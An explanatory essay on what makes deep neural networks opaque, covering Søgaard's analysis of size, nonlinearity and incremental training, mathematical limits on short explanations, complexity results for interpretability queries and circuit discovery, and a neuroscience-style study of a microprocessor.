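To make a neural network less opaque, engineers could round its weights to simple values, use only linear units, shrink it or train it differently, but a change helps only if it removes a cause of the opacity. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard asks which properties are enough on their own to make a model opaque.

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers). A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on a scan that looks like a tumour or by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms who had cancer. He treats both kinds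 of opacity as failures of functional transparency in Creel's sense. Inference-opacity concerns the learned algorithm, so it bears more directly on whether people can understand a trained model.

### Adding one property at a time

To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard starts with a small model that people can already follow, adds that one property, and asks whether experts could still follow the result. If they could not, the property is sufficient for opacity. Taking the property away from an opaque network would be a poor test, because the network might stay opaque for other reasons. Søgaard answers the question by reasoning about examples and does not run experiments on people.

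His starting models are small decision trees, such as the one for the coloured shapes, and Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Suppose half of all objects have label 1, and boxes make up 90% of the 1s and 50% of the 0s. For a box, the classifier compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and gives label 1 a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. For a cylinder, the values are 0.05 and 0.25, so the probability of label 1 is about 17%. A person can work out these percentages by counting training examples.

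The first property is size, which Søgaard argues is sufficient for inference-opacity, even in a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters that a reader could inspect one by one. In a 50-word film review, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones, and in a 100-word review eight might outweigh four. As the reviews get longer, the relevant words soon exceed what anyone can hold in working memory. Size is not sufficient for training-opacity, however, because each parameter of even a huge Naive Bayes classifier comes from a simple count.

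The example supports only the narrower conclusion that size can prevent people from taking in a whole decision. They may still be able to answer simpler questions about it. Suppose the word "dull" is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. Deleting one "dull" then multiplies the odds that the review is positive by four, whatever the other words are and however many words the classifier knows. A reader can still say how this change would alter the output, which is one of the three abilities that make up understanding. In a large neural network, by contrast, the effect of deleting a word may depend on all the others.

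The size of modern networks is a serious obstacle to understanding them. Søgaard mentions pruning methods that remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million parameters would still have 50,000. Even recognising that two networks are the same can be difficult, because ten hidden units in a layer can appear in 3,628,800 orders without changing the output, provided each unit keeps its connections.

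Continuity means using quantities that vary smoothly rather than a few distinct categories. People may find categories easier to reason about, but Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and a small decision tree that tests whether someone is over a certain height and older than 15 is easy to follow even though height and age are continuous. If continuity is not a source of opacity, restricting a network's weights to two values will not make it transparent.

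Nonlinearity has a worse reputation. In a linear model, each input adds a fixed amount to the score for every unit of increase, and in a nonlinear model the amount can vary. Søgaard points out that simple tax systems are nonlinear, because a different rate applies above a threshold. The tree for the coloured shapes is nonlinear too. He also chains two functions of the kind he has in mind when he discusses ReLUs:

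- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is greater than 30, and otherwise f(x) = x
- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is greater than 15, and otherwise g(x) = x

For x up to 15, neither condition applies and the result is x. Between 15 and 30, only the condition on g applies, so the result is 4x + 3. Above 30, both apply, and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19. No ReLU network can compute this function exactly, because it jumps from 123 to about 379 as x passes 30, and the output of a ReLU network is continuous. A reader can still follow the chain. Søgaard accepts that a long chain would be hard to follow, but attributes the difficulty to size.

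Søgaard calls parameters without a defined meaning "instrumental". Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit should stand for, and some philosophers think this makes neural networks opaque. He compares hidden units to compound variables such as mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that tests an object's mass is no more opaque than one that tests its volume. The comparison favors his argument, though, because people already know what mass is. His other examples are fairer, such as clustering methods, which sort data into groups that may match no category people use. Computer scientists generally count these methods as transparent when the models are small.

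The remaining property, incrementality, means that training updates the parameters after each small batch of data. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target. If the targets are 1 and then 3, the weight goes to 0.5 and then 1.75. In the opposite order, it goes to 1.5 and then 1.25. A method that averaged the targets would give 2 in either order. Someone who sees only the final weight and the set of examples cannot tell how the examples produced the weight, so even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque.

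Methods that are guaranteed to reach the same result in any order are an exception. Søgaard's example is ID5R, an algorithm that builds a decision tree incrementally but always produces the same tree from the same data. By contrast, incrementality does not affect inference-opacity. Since training starts from random weights, an untrained network could by chance start with the same weights that another network reached through training, and the two would be equally easy or hard to follow.

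| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without defined meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

### Other accounts of where opacity comes from

In an influential 2016 account, Jenna Burrell attributed part of the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and assign meaning. On this view, opacity depends on how a model relates to its readers, and the number of parameters is only a rough measure of it. A small model might be harder to understand than a large one if only the large model's parts matched familiar ideas. Søgaard's examples do not rule this out, because most use variables that people already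 understand, such as words, shapes and mass.

Florian Boge separates how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it learned from them. He illustrates what-opacity with particle physics, where Chang and colleagues (2018) studied networks that had to recognise signs of a hypothetical particle. They found out what the networks relied on without examining the weights, by removing the information about one physical quantity at a time from the data and measuring how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, the networks still had some success without the information about its mass. When the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the detected particles fly apart, the networks could only guess.

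Søgaard considers the two distinctions loosely related, but he doubts Boge's claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Researchers also describe other methods as inference-opaque, including ensembles that combine the outputs of many models. Boge is also more worried about parameters without meaning, largely because he asks a different question, which is whether scientists can use a network to understand the world. Meaningless parameters give them little to connect with a physical mechanism, even if they can follow the calculation. Beisbart (2026) suggests that philosophers could either use "opacity" as an umbrella term for such difficulties or reserve it for one specific problem that helps explain them. If it is an umbrella term, there is no reason to expect opacity to have a single source.

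The most direct disagreement is with Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, which calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, perhaps only in pieces. Linear models with many inputs are intelligible but not fathomable. Deep networks are neither, because they are nonlinear and have extremely many inputs. They are only tractable, meaning that every operation has an exact definition, which is true of all technical systems.

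Søgaard objects that linearity cannot be what makes a model intelligible. He imagines a decision tree that is nonlinear but easy to understand. It takes the probability from a small Naive Bayes classifier and returns "confident" if that probability is above 80% or below 20%, and "not confident" otherwise. With the numbers above, it would return "confident" for a cylinder (17%) and "not confident" for a box (64%).

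This does not refute Zerilli, who says only that a model remains intelligible as long as it is linear, not that every intelligible model is linear. His own table of systems lists boosted decision trees and random forests as intelligible, and both are nonlinear. But his text gives no clear reason why a forest of many trees should be intelligible and a network should not. Søgaard adds that a deep network can generally be translated into a decision tree. The translated tree can be enormous, which supports Søgaard's view that size determines whether a model is intelligible. But its tests may involve weighted sums of many inputs, which are harder to interpret than a question about colour or age.

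Zerilli also claims that long linear models are obscure only because of human limits such as working memory, while networks are opaque in principle because it is "practically impossible" to disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. But this is also a practical limit, though a more severe one. Interaction still contributes to opacity. The film-review classifier stays partly understandable at a million parameters because its words do not interact.

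### Properties in combination

A test that adds properties one at a time could miss properties that make a model opaque only in combination. Søgaard replies that deep networks do not all share the five properties, since some have no nonlinear units and others use only two-valued parameters. He also points to online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as new data arrive. They are trained incrementally and their parameters have no defined meaning, yet small forests are easy to follow. He has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties, and he proposes as a bold hypothesis that there are none.

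The forests show that one pair of properties is harmless, but leave other combinations untested. Consider a layer that doubles its input. Ten such layers in a row are as easy to understand as one, because together they multiply the input by 1,024. Now suppose that each layer also folds the result back, so that it returns 2x for inputs up to 0.5 and 2 − 2x for inputs from 0.5 to 1. Two ReLUs are enough for this:

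2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

One folding layer is easy to understand. Ten in a row have only twenty hidden units, but the graph of their output has 1,024 straight segments, and they turn 0.3 into 0.8 and 0.301 into 0.224. Neither the fold nor the number of layers causes much trouble alone, but together they make it hard to predict how a small change in the input will affect the output.

Søgaard could call this another case of size only by counting segments, since the network does not have many parameters. A person who notices that all ten layers are identical can also find a shortcut by multiplying the input by 512, dropping the whole-number part and folding once. For 0.3 this gives 153.6, then 0.6, then 0.8. How hard the network is to follow therefore depends partly on whether the reader has spotted the pattern.

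### Small models that are hard to follow

*AlgZoo*, a collection of models published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), provides a more realistic test of the hypothesis. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on algorithmic tasks. Some are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, and others are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding these models. Full understanding is a demanding standard, and people might give a fair account of why a model produces its outputs without meeting it. Even so, this is evidence against the idea that small models pose no problem.

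Søgaard could reply that a model with 1,408 parameters is not small. But if "small" means that a person can hold the whole model in mind, the hypothesis is close to true by definition. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much computation a recurrent network does, since the network can use the same eight parameters in thousands of steps.

Rule 110 is an extreme example of a small rule applied many times. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to their neighbours. Each cell is 0 or 1. A 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays 1 unless both of its neighbours are 1, in which case it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, the next few rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. If l, c and r are the values of the left-hand neighbour, the cell and the right-hand neighbour, a network with three hidden units can compute the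 cell's next value:

ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c + r − 1) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2).

Rule 110 is one of the 256 simplest cellular automaton rules. Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* reports that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Although the researchers knew the rule, they took several years to develop the ideas and tools for the proof, according to Wolfram Science. Esolang's *Rule 110* explains that a proof Matthew Cook published in 2004 also shows that some questions about the rule are undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer them. One is whether a given moving pattern, called a glider, will ever appear from certain starting rows. The proof of universality requires a pattern that repeats endlessly in both directions, and nobody has shown that the rule is universal when it starts from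 a finite pattern. A trained model with a finite input and a fixed number of steps doesn't raise undecidable questions of this sort, because one can always run it to find out what it does. But running it may be the only way to find out, which Wolfram Science calls computational irreducibility.

Pseudorandom generators are short programs designed to produce output that is hard to predict. One type repeatedly squares a number, divides by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. If the fixed number is 253 and the start is 3, the results are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31 and 202. If the program outputs 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, it produces 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Starting from 5, it produces 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The rule is easy to state, but people can't see from it where the two sequences will differ. Someone who knows that 253 is 11 × 23 can use number theory to calculate a distant digit without calculating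 all the earlier ones. If the fixed number has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this without knowing its factors, which can be kept secret.

Anyone who knows one of these rules knows the algorithm, so the program is functionally transparent. Whether they understand it depends on what they need to do. They can predict the next row of Rule 110 and say how changing one cell would affect it. They would generally have to run the program to predict the millionth row, and run it again to find the effect of a change. They might also be unable to foresee when the program would fail if someone used it for a practical purpose.

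Whether these programs refute Søgaard's hypothesis depends on what counts as explaining *why* an output occurs. They are not inference-opaque if it is enough to say that the rule produces the output after a million steps, but some of them probably are if the explanation has to be shorter than the run. Zerilli quotes David Marr's description of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", which fits the second reading. Marr doubted that people could understand the most complex of these processes.

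### Human decision-makers

Opacity matters most when a more transparent alternative is available, and the alternative to a network is often a person. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, tells her that his breathing is shallow at night. She diagnoses sleep apnoea, but Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows and suspects that they influenced her. If he complains to a medical board, the board cannot settle this by asking Mary, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. She may also have forgotten the earlier patients who gave her the bias.

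By contrast, engineers can print every calculation behind a network's diagnosis. They can also save the starting weights and the order of the training data, whereas nobody has a record of all Mary's experiences. Søgaard concludes that, in practice, networks are less opaque than people.

This is convincing as a claim about access to information, but less so as a claim about understanding. Søgaard himself says an explanation in terms of billions of neurons would not be useful, and a printout of millions of multiplications has the same drawback. People also find each other easier to understand because their minds are similar.

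Another advantage of networks is that investigators can experiment on them freely. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph, the board could edit out his eyebrows, run the same network again and compare the results, then do the same for a thousand other patients. The board could not test Mary the same way, because she would remember Eric.

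## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that people will find short descriptions that still match what a network computes when the network does complicated things. Such descriptions would help if size is what makes a network hard to follow. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights, and nobody they know feels able to grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

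### Short code and long weights

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no known short list of this kind. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve a player's game, and instruction books have largely failed to distil good play.

Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to resist compression because the world is full of peculiarities. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, for example, and are often held by children and clowns. Nobody could derive such facts from a general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading these at one per second would take 28 hours,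 and people could not make sense of even the smaller networks. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a few summary quantities could describe a brain the way temperature and pressure describe a gas, because gas molecules are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique.

Go and photographs resist compression for different reasons, though. The training code, the training data and the random starting weights together determine the trained weights, so they completely describe those weights. For photographs, the data make this description very long. But some Go programs learn only by playing against themselves. The rules of Go, the training code and the seed of a random-number generator would fit on a few pages, and a computer that repeated the same arithmetic could recover every weight from them. In this sense the weights compress extremely well, but nobody could use those pages to predict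 how the program would answer a given move without first carrying out an enormous calculation.

Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and suggest that researchers could also look for a proof that no such language is adequate. They do not claim to have proved that understanding is impossible.

### Most functions have no short description

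Counting is enough to prove that some labellings have no short description. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to label the four coloured objects with 0s and 1s, but only seven strings of at most two bits: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each string can describe only one labelling, so under any code at least nine of the 16 labellings need a description longer than two bits.

As inputs are added, the number of possible functions quickly outgrows the number of short descriptions. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2^1,024 functions that assign yes or no to each, a number with 309 digits. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 = 2^101 − 1 descriptions of at most 100 bits, so fewer than one function in 2^923 has a description that short. Even a limit of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters in a text file, is enough for fewer than one function in eight million.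 Listing all the outputs takes 1,024 bits, and nearly every function has no description much shorter than that.

A very short description can match a yes/no function on at least half of its inputs, because either "always yes" or "always no" must do so. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that short descriptions usually can't be much more accurate than this. Suppose a function on 1,024 inputs is chosen at random. Any fixed description then has a one in two chance of matching it on each input, independently of the others. The chance that the description matches on at least 768 inputs, which is three quarters of them, is below 2^−184. There are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of at most 100 bits, so the chance that at least one of them is this accurate is below 2^−83.

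Rao's proof of this result works only for descriptions up to about 18% as long as the full list of outputs. Rao states the result for descriptions almost as long as the list, which cannot be correct. A description could list 600 of the 1,024 outputs and use one more bit to give the more common answer among the other 424. This would take 601 bits, plus a short program to read them, and would be right for at least 812 inputs (79%) for any function.

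### Trained networks are not random

The network that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, so a random function of them would take 2^784 bits to describe, more than any computer could store. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits. Any network that fits in a computer therefore computes one of the rare functions with a comparatively short description, and the counting argument does not show whether those 32 million bits could be reduced to 1,000.

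Counting also shows that nearly all possible settings of the weights have no short description, but training doesn't pick a setting at random. The model with a single weight could have ended up with any number its memory can hold, and it approached 3 because the examples followed a simple rule. Many settings also compute the same function, so a particular list of weights can contain a lot of detail that doesn't affect the output. How far a trained network can be compressed depends on the patterns in its data, so counting the possible settings can't determine it.

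A useful explanation also does not have to cover every input. Most of the 2^784 possible images look like static, and an explanation of a handwriting-recognition network could be wrong about all of those without misleading anyone.

### Trading error against size

Søgaard treats the search for an explanation as a compromise between faithfulness and brevity. He compares it to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where half a page has to leave out more than a full page does. The best explanation is then the one that minimises

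error + w × size.

The error measures how much the explanation disagrees with the network, and the weight w represents how much accuracy people will give up for brevity. Engineers use the same kind of sum when they train a model and penalise complexity as well as error, so Søgaard hopes to apply existing learning theory to explanations.

For example, suppose a network reads ten yes-or-no answers on a loan application. It approves applicants who have a job, unless they also have three particular kinds of debt, and it ignores the other six answers. Suppose all 1,024 combinations of answers are equally common, and let the size of an explanation be the number of answers it mentions.

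| Explanation | Size | Error | Sum if w = 0.01 | Sum if w = 0.05 | Sum if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses everyone | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | **0.4375** |
| It approves anyone with a job | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0725 | **0.1125** | 0.4625 |
| The full rule | 4 | 0 | **0.04** | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Each of the three explanations is the best for some value of w, and the mathematics does not determine which value to use. An explanation that mentions two or three answers is never the best, because it can't be more accurate than the one about jobs. All the remaining improvement in accuracy comes from adding the fourth answer.

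The error also depends on how common each kind of applicant is. The explanation about jobs is wrong only for applicants with a job and all three debts, who make up 64 of the 1,024 combinations. If only one real applicant in 1,000 belongs to this group, the error drops to 0.001, and the full rule is worth its extra length only if w is below about 0.0003. A bank could use the shorter explanation to forecast the number of approvals, but it would be useless to an applicant in that group.

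### Explanations as short programs

Rao measures the length of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, since a program can include a translator from one language to another. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

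This theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with the list of weights. The counting network for the coloured shapes takes nine numbers to specify, but a shorter rule, that the label is 1 when r equals c, matches it on all four objects. For a large network, the theorem does not establish whether such a rule exists, because no general method can compute the length of the shortest program. It also guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model, possibly on an input that never occurs.

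Rao suggests that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal mental effort needed to understand a function. The self-taught Go program, Rule 110 and the generator that repeatedly squares a number are counterexamples because they are short but hard to predict.

Another of Rao's results concerns functions that change gradually. Suppose that each of a model's inputs lies between 0 and 1, and that the outputs at any two points in the input space never differ by more than the distance between those points. Someone could describe the model by dividing the input space into small cubes and listing the output at the centre of each. For the list to be within 0.1 of the correct output everywhere, it needs five entries for a model with one input, 64 for a model with two, and 16^10, or about a trillion, for a model with ten.

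Rao attributes the difficulty of explaining models with many inputs to this growth, but it shows only that such a list would be enough, not that it is necessary. A model that averages its ten inputs also changes gradually, and one line describes it. Rao offers another theorem, meant to show that all gradually changing functions need long descriptions. The theorem fails for a model that always outputs 0.5, which one number describes exactly. Such a bound could hold, at most, for the most irregular functions of this kind.

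Explanations of a small region are easier to shorten. If the output can't change by more than 0.1 within a region, quoting the output at its centre is accurate to within 0.1 throughout. Rao claims that explanations of larger regions can be short too, but the proof omits the bits needed to store the values that its program looks up for each part of the region. The result for small regions is sound but weak, because someone who knows that a model's output is about 0.7 for a certain patient, and for all very similar patients, still doesn't know which larger changes would affect the output.

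Rao concludes that no regulator can pursue unrestricted capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. This is right if a short explanation has to reproduce every output of any model. But people who face an automated decision often ask for much less, such as what they would have to change to get a different result.

### Questions about a single decision

Even this can take too much computation for a computer that has every weight. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study how the work needed to answer such questions grows with model size, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The table applies their questions to the loan network and an applicant it refused, who has a job and all three debts.

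| Query | What it asks | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Can changing at most k inputs reverse the output? | Yes, even for k = 1: the applicant can pay off one debt |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Do k or fewer of the inputs guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | Yes for k = 3 (the three debts), but not for k = 2 |
| Check sufficient reason | Do these particular inputs guarantee the output? | Not the job and two debts, because the third debt matters |
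| Count completions | If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the rest get a yes? | For applicants with a job, 448 of 512 |

A computer can answer all of these by trying every combination of inputs, but only for small models. At a billion combinations per second, 50 inputs would take 13 days and 100 inputs would take 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

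For *NP-complete* problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any of these problems would give fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. For *coNP-complete* problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample showing that the answer is no, but there is no known quick way to confirm a yes. For *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems, even checking a proposed solution is as hard as a coNP-complete problem. *#P-complete* problems require counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder still.

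| Query | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The fewest input changes that alter a perceptron's output are easy to find because the inputs do not interact. Suppose a perceptron has weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 6. With all four inputs on, the sum is 11. Switching off the input with the largest weight reduces the sum to 6, which is still enough, and switching off the next largest reduces it to 3. The minimum is therefore two changes, and there is no need to try other pairs. This shortcut fails in a network with hidden units, where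 the effect of one change can depend on the others.

To prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks, Barceló and colleagues start from another problem known to be hard. A simple construction shows the idea. Imagine a museum where each corridor joins two junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The network has one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there. For a corridor between junctions a and b, a hidden unit computes

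ReLU(1 − a − b),

which is 1 if the corridor is unwatched and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if all of the hidden units give 0. Starting from an empty museum, the smallest number of inputs that someone must change to get a 1 is the smallest number of guards that can watch every corridor. With five junctions in a ring, the answer is three. Finding it for museums of any size and layout is NP-complete, so finding the minimum change for any network must be at least as hard.

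This network is functionally transparent by any standard. Its rule fits into one sentence, and every hidden unit has an obvious meaning. Someone who knows the rule can immediately tell what any particular change would do, but in a large museum they may be unable to find the smallest change that would reverse the output.

The results are consistent with the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but they don't show which of the two is easier. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, although anyone can read off a sufficient reason by following the input's path through the tree. Exact counting is hard for perceptrons, although a computer can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, efficient approximation is not possible for networks in general.

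Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow and deep networks, using a finer measure of difficulty and another unproven assumption. For networks whose weights have few digits, they show that the minimum change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6. Their proof only covers large gaps in depth, so it doesn't imply that adding a seventh layer makes the problem harder.

These are all worst-case results. If the usual assumptions are true, no general-purpose explanation tool can be both fast and exact for every network. The class includes networks like the museum, which was built to contain a difficult puzzle, and a network trained on loan applications may be much easier to explain. With ten inputs, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations. Engineers also routinely solve large scheduling problems from an NP-complete class. Barceló and colleagues recognise the focus on worst cases as a limitation,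 and they do not claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people.

### Finding the part of a network that does the work

Another way to shorten an explanation is to leave out most of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard circuits are to find. In the paper, a circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network after everything else is removed. A local circuit must do this only for certain known inputs, and a global circuit for all possible inputs. A *minimal* circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit, while a *minimum* circuit is the smallest sufficient circuit in the network.

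The counting network for the coloured shapes,

1 − ReLU(r + c) + 2 ReLU(r + c − 1),

shows why testing units one at a time is not enough. For the red cylinder, the hidden units contribute −2 and +2, so the output is 1. Without the first unit the output is 3, and without the second it is −1, so both seem indispensable. But without either of them the output is 1 again. Adolfi and colleagues would not count the remaining constant as a sufficient circuit, because they require a connected path from input to output, but units can cancel in the same way in larger networks. To be certain that a circuit contains nothing superfluous, one may have to remove units in combination, and 100 units have 2^100 combinations.

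The constant also shows how a local match can mislead. It gives the correct output for the red cylinder and the blue box but the wrong one for the other two objects, and it does no counting. Adolfi and colleagues use the difference between local and global circuits to help explain "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified version of a network matches the original on some inputs but not in general.

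One of their central queries is to find, for a given network and input, a sufficient circuit with no more than a given number of units. They find that many versions of this query are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. For many of the hard queries, efficient methods can't guarantee even an approximate answer, whether they are allowed to return circuits slightly larger than the smallest or to make occasional mistakes.

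They also identify easier goals. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is sufficient and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. Its other units may be superfluous, so it may be far from the shortest description. For a single input, one can find such a circuit by removing units one after another until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most one run of the network per unit.

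Adolfi and colleagues defend their use of worst cases by pointing out that researchers still know little about which of these problems are easy. They add that existing methods often find circuits that conflict with each other or do not behave like the network. These failures fit the theory, but poor methods could also cause them, and they don't show that trained networks are as hard to analyze as the worst cases. Even with a fast method for finding circuits, someone would still have to work out what the units compute together.

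*Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extend complexity analysis to other types of model, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Transparency and exact numbers

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) derive a different sort of limit in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*. They start from a demand in policy debates that legislators, operators, users and other affected people be able to see the factors that determine an automated decision. They call this algorithmic transparency and propose, as a minimum condition, that running an algorithm on a machine must not alter the function it is supposed to compute.

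Digital computers can violate this condition because they cannot store most real numbers exactly. A program can only approximate π, for instance, though to any desired precision. One program might approach it from below, with 3, 3.1 and 3.14, and another from above, with 4, 3.2 and 3.15. An implementation is transparent in this sense if its result depends only on the number, not on which approximation the computer received. Boche and colleagues prove that a digital computer can implement a function transparently exactly when it can compute the function to any required accuracy from sufficiently accurate inputs.

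Their main example is the reconstruction of images from incomplete measurements, as in a medical scanner. Suppose a scanner's single measurement of two unknown brightnesses gives 1.01x₁ + x₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs fit this equation. A common strategy, basis pursuit, chooses the pair whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which here is x₁ ≈ 0.99 and x₂ = 0. If the coefficients were 1 and 1.01 instead, the answer would be x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≈ 0.99. The solution jumps at the point where the coefficients are equal. A computer that has only approximations of two equal coefficients can never confirm that they are equal, however precise the approximations are, and a tiny error can switch its answer from one solution to the other.

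Boche and colleagues report a proof that no algorithm on a digital computer can reliably solve every basis pursuit problem, even when it has to find only one of several equally good solutions. They report the same result for a related method. A general algorithm for basis pursuit does exist for an idealised analogue machine that handles real numbers exactly, as long as the problem involves no complex numbers, but it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine.

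The limit applies to finding a general solver, including by training a network to be one, but not to running an existing network. Boche and colleagues note that a digital computer can compute the output of a ReLU network to any desired accuracy, so even a network with a billion weights meets their condition. They accept that such a network may still be a black box and that finding which factors influence it would take further analysis. Their condition is not necessary for functional transparency in Creel's sense either, because an engineer can know exactly which algorithm a computer runs, including how it rounds numbers, even if that algorithm sometimes gives the wrong image.

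## Systems whose every part is known

Researchers have studied a few systems in which they could inspect and alter every part. If they failed to understand such a system, missing data cannot be the reason.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for analysing brains to a chip that engineers fully understand. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of a nearly identical chip in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. A simulation based on this map can run old video games and gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

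Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers ran ten seconds of each game as it started up.

Engineering students learn how such a processor works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that control the other parts, including an arithmetic unit and registers that each hold one byte. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

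Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do once that part is disabled. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. They found that 1,560 transistors each stopped all three games when jammed, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 stopped none.

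No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so none of the 186 is a Donkey Kong transistor. Suppose that the damage prevents an adder from carrying. The adder still gets 4 + 1 right, because 100 + 001 in binary needs no carry and gives 101, or 5. But 3 + 1 is 011 + 001, and without carrying the adder gives 010, or 2. If only Donkey Kong needs a sum like 3 + 1 while it starts up, only Donkey Kong stops. Knowing only that Donkey Kong stopped isn't enough to predict what will happen to a fourth game, but someone who knows that the damaged part carries digits can work out which other programs will go wrong.

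The other methods found plenty of structure, some of it real, but it didn't add up to the known design:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
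| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | They are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

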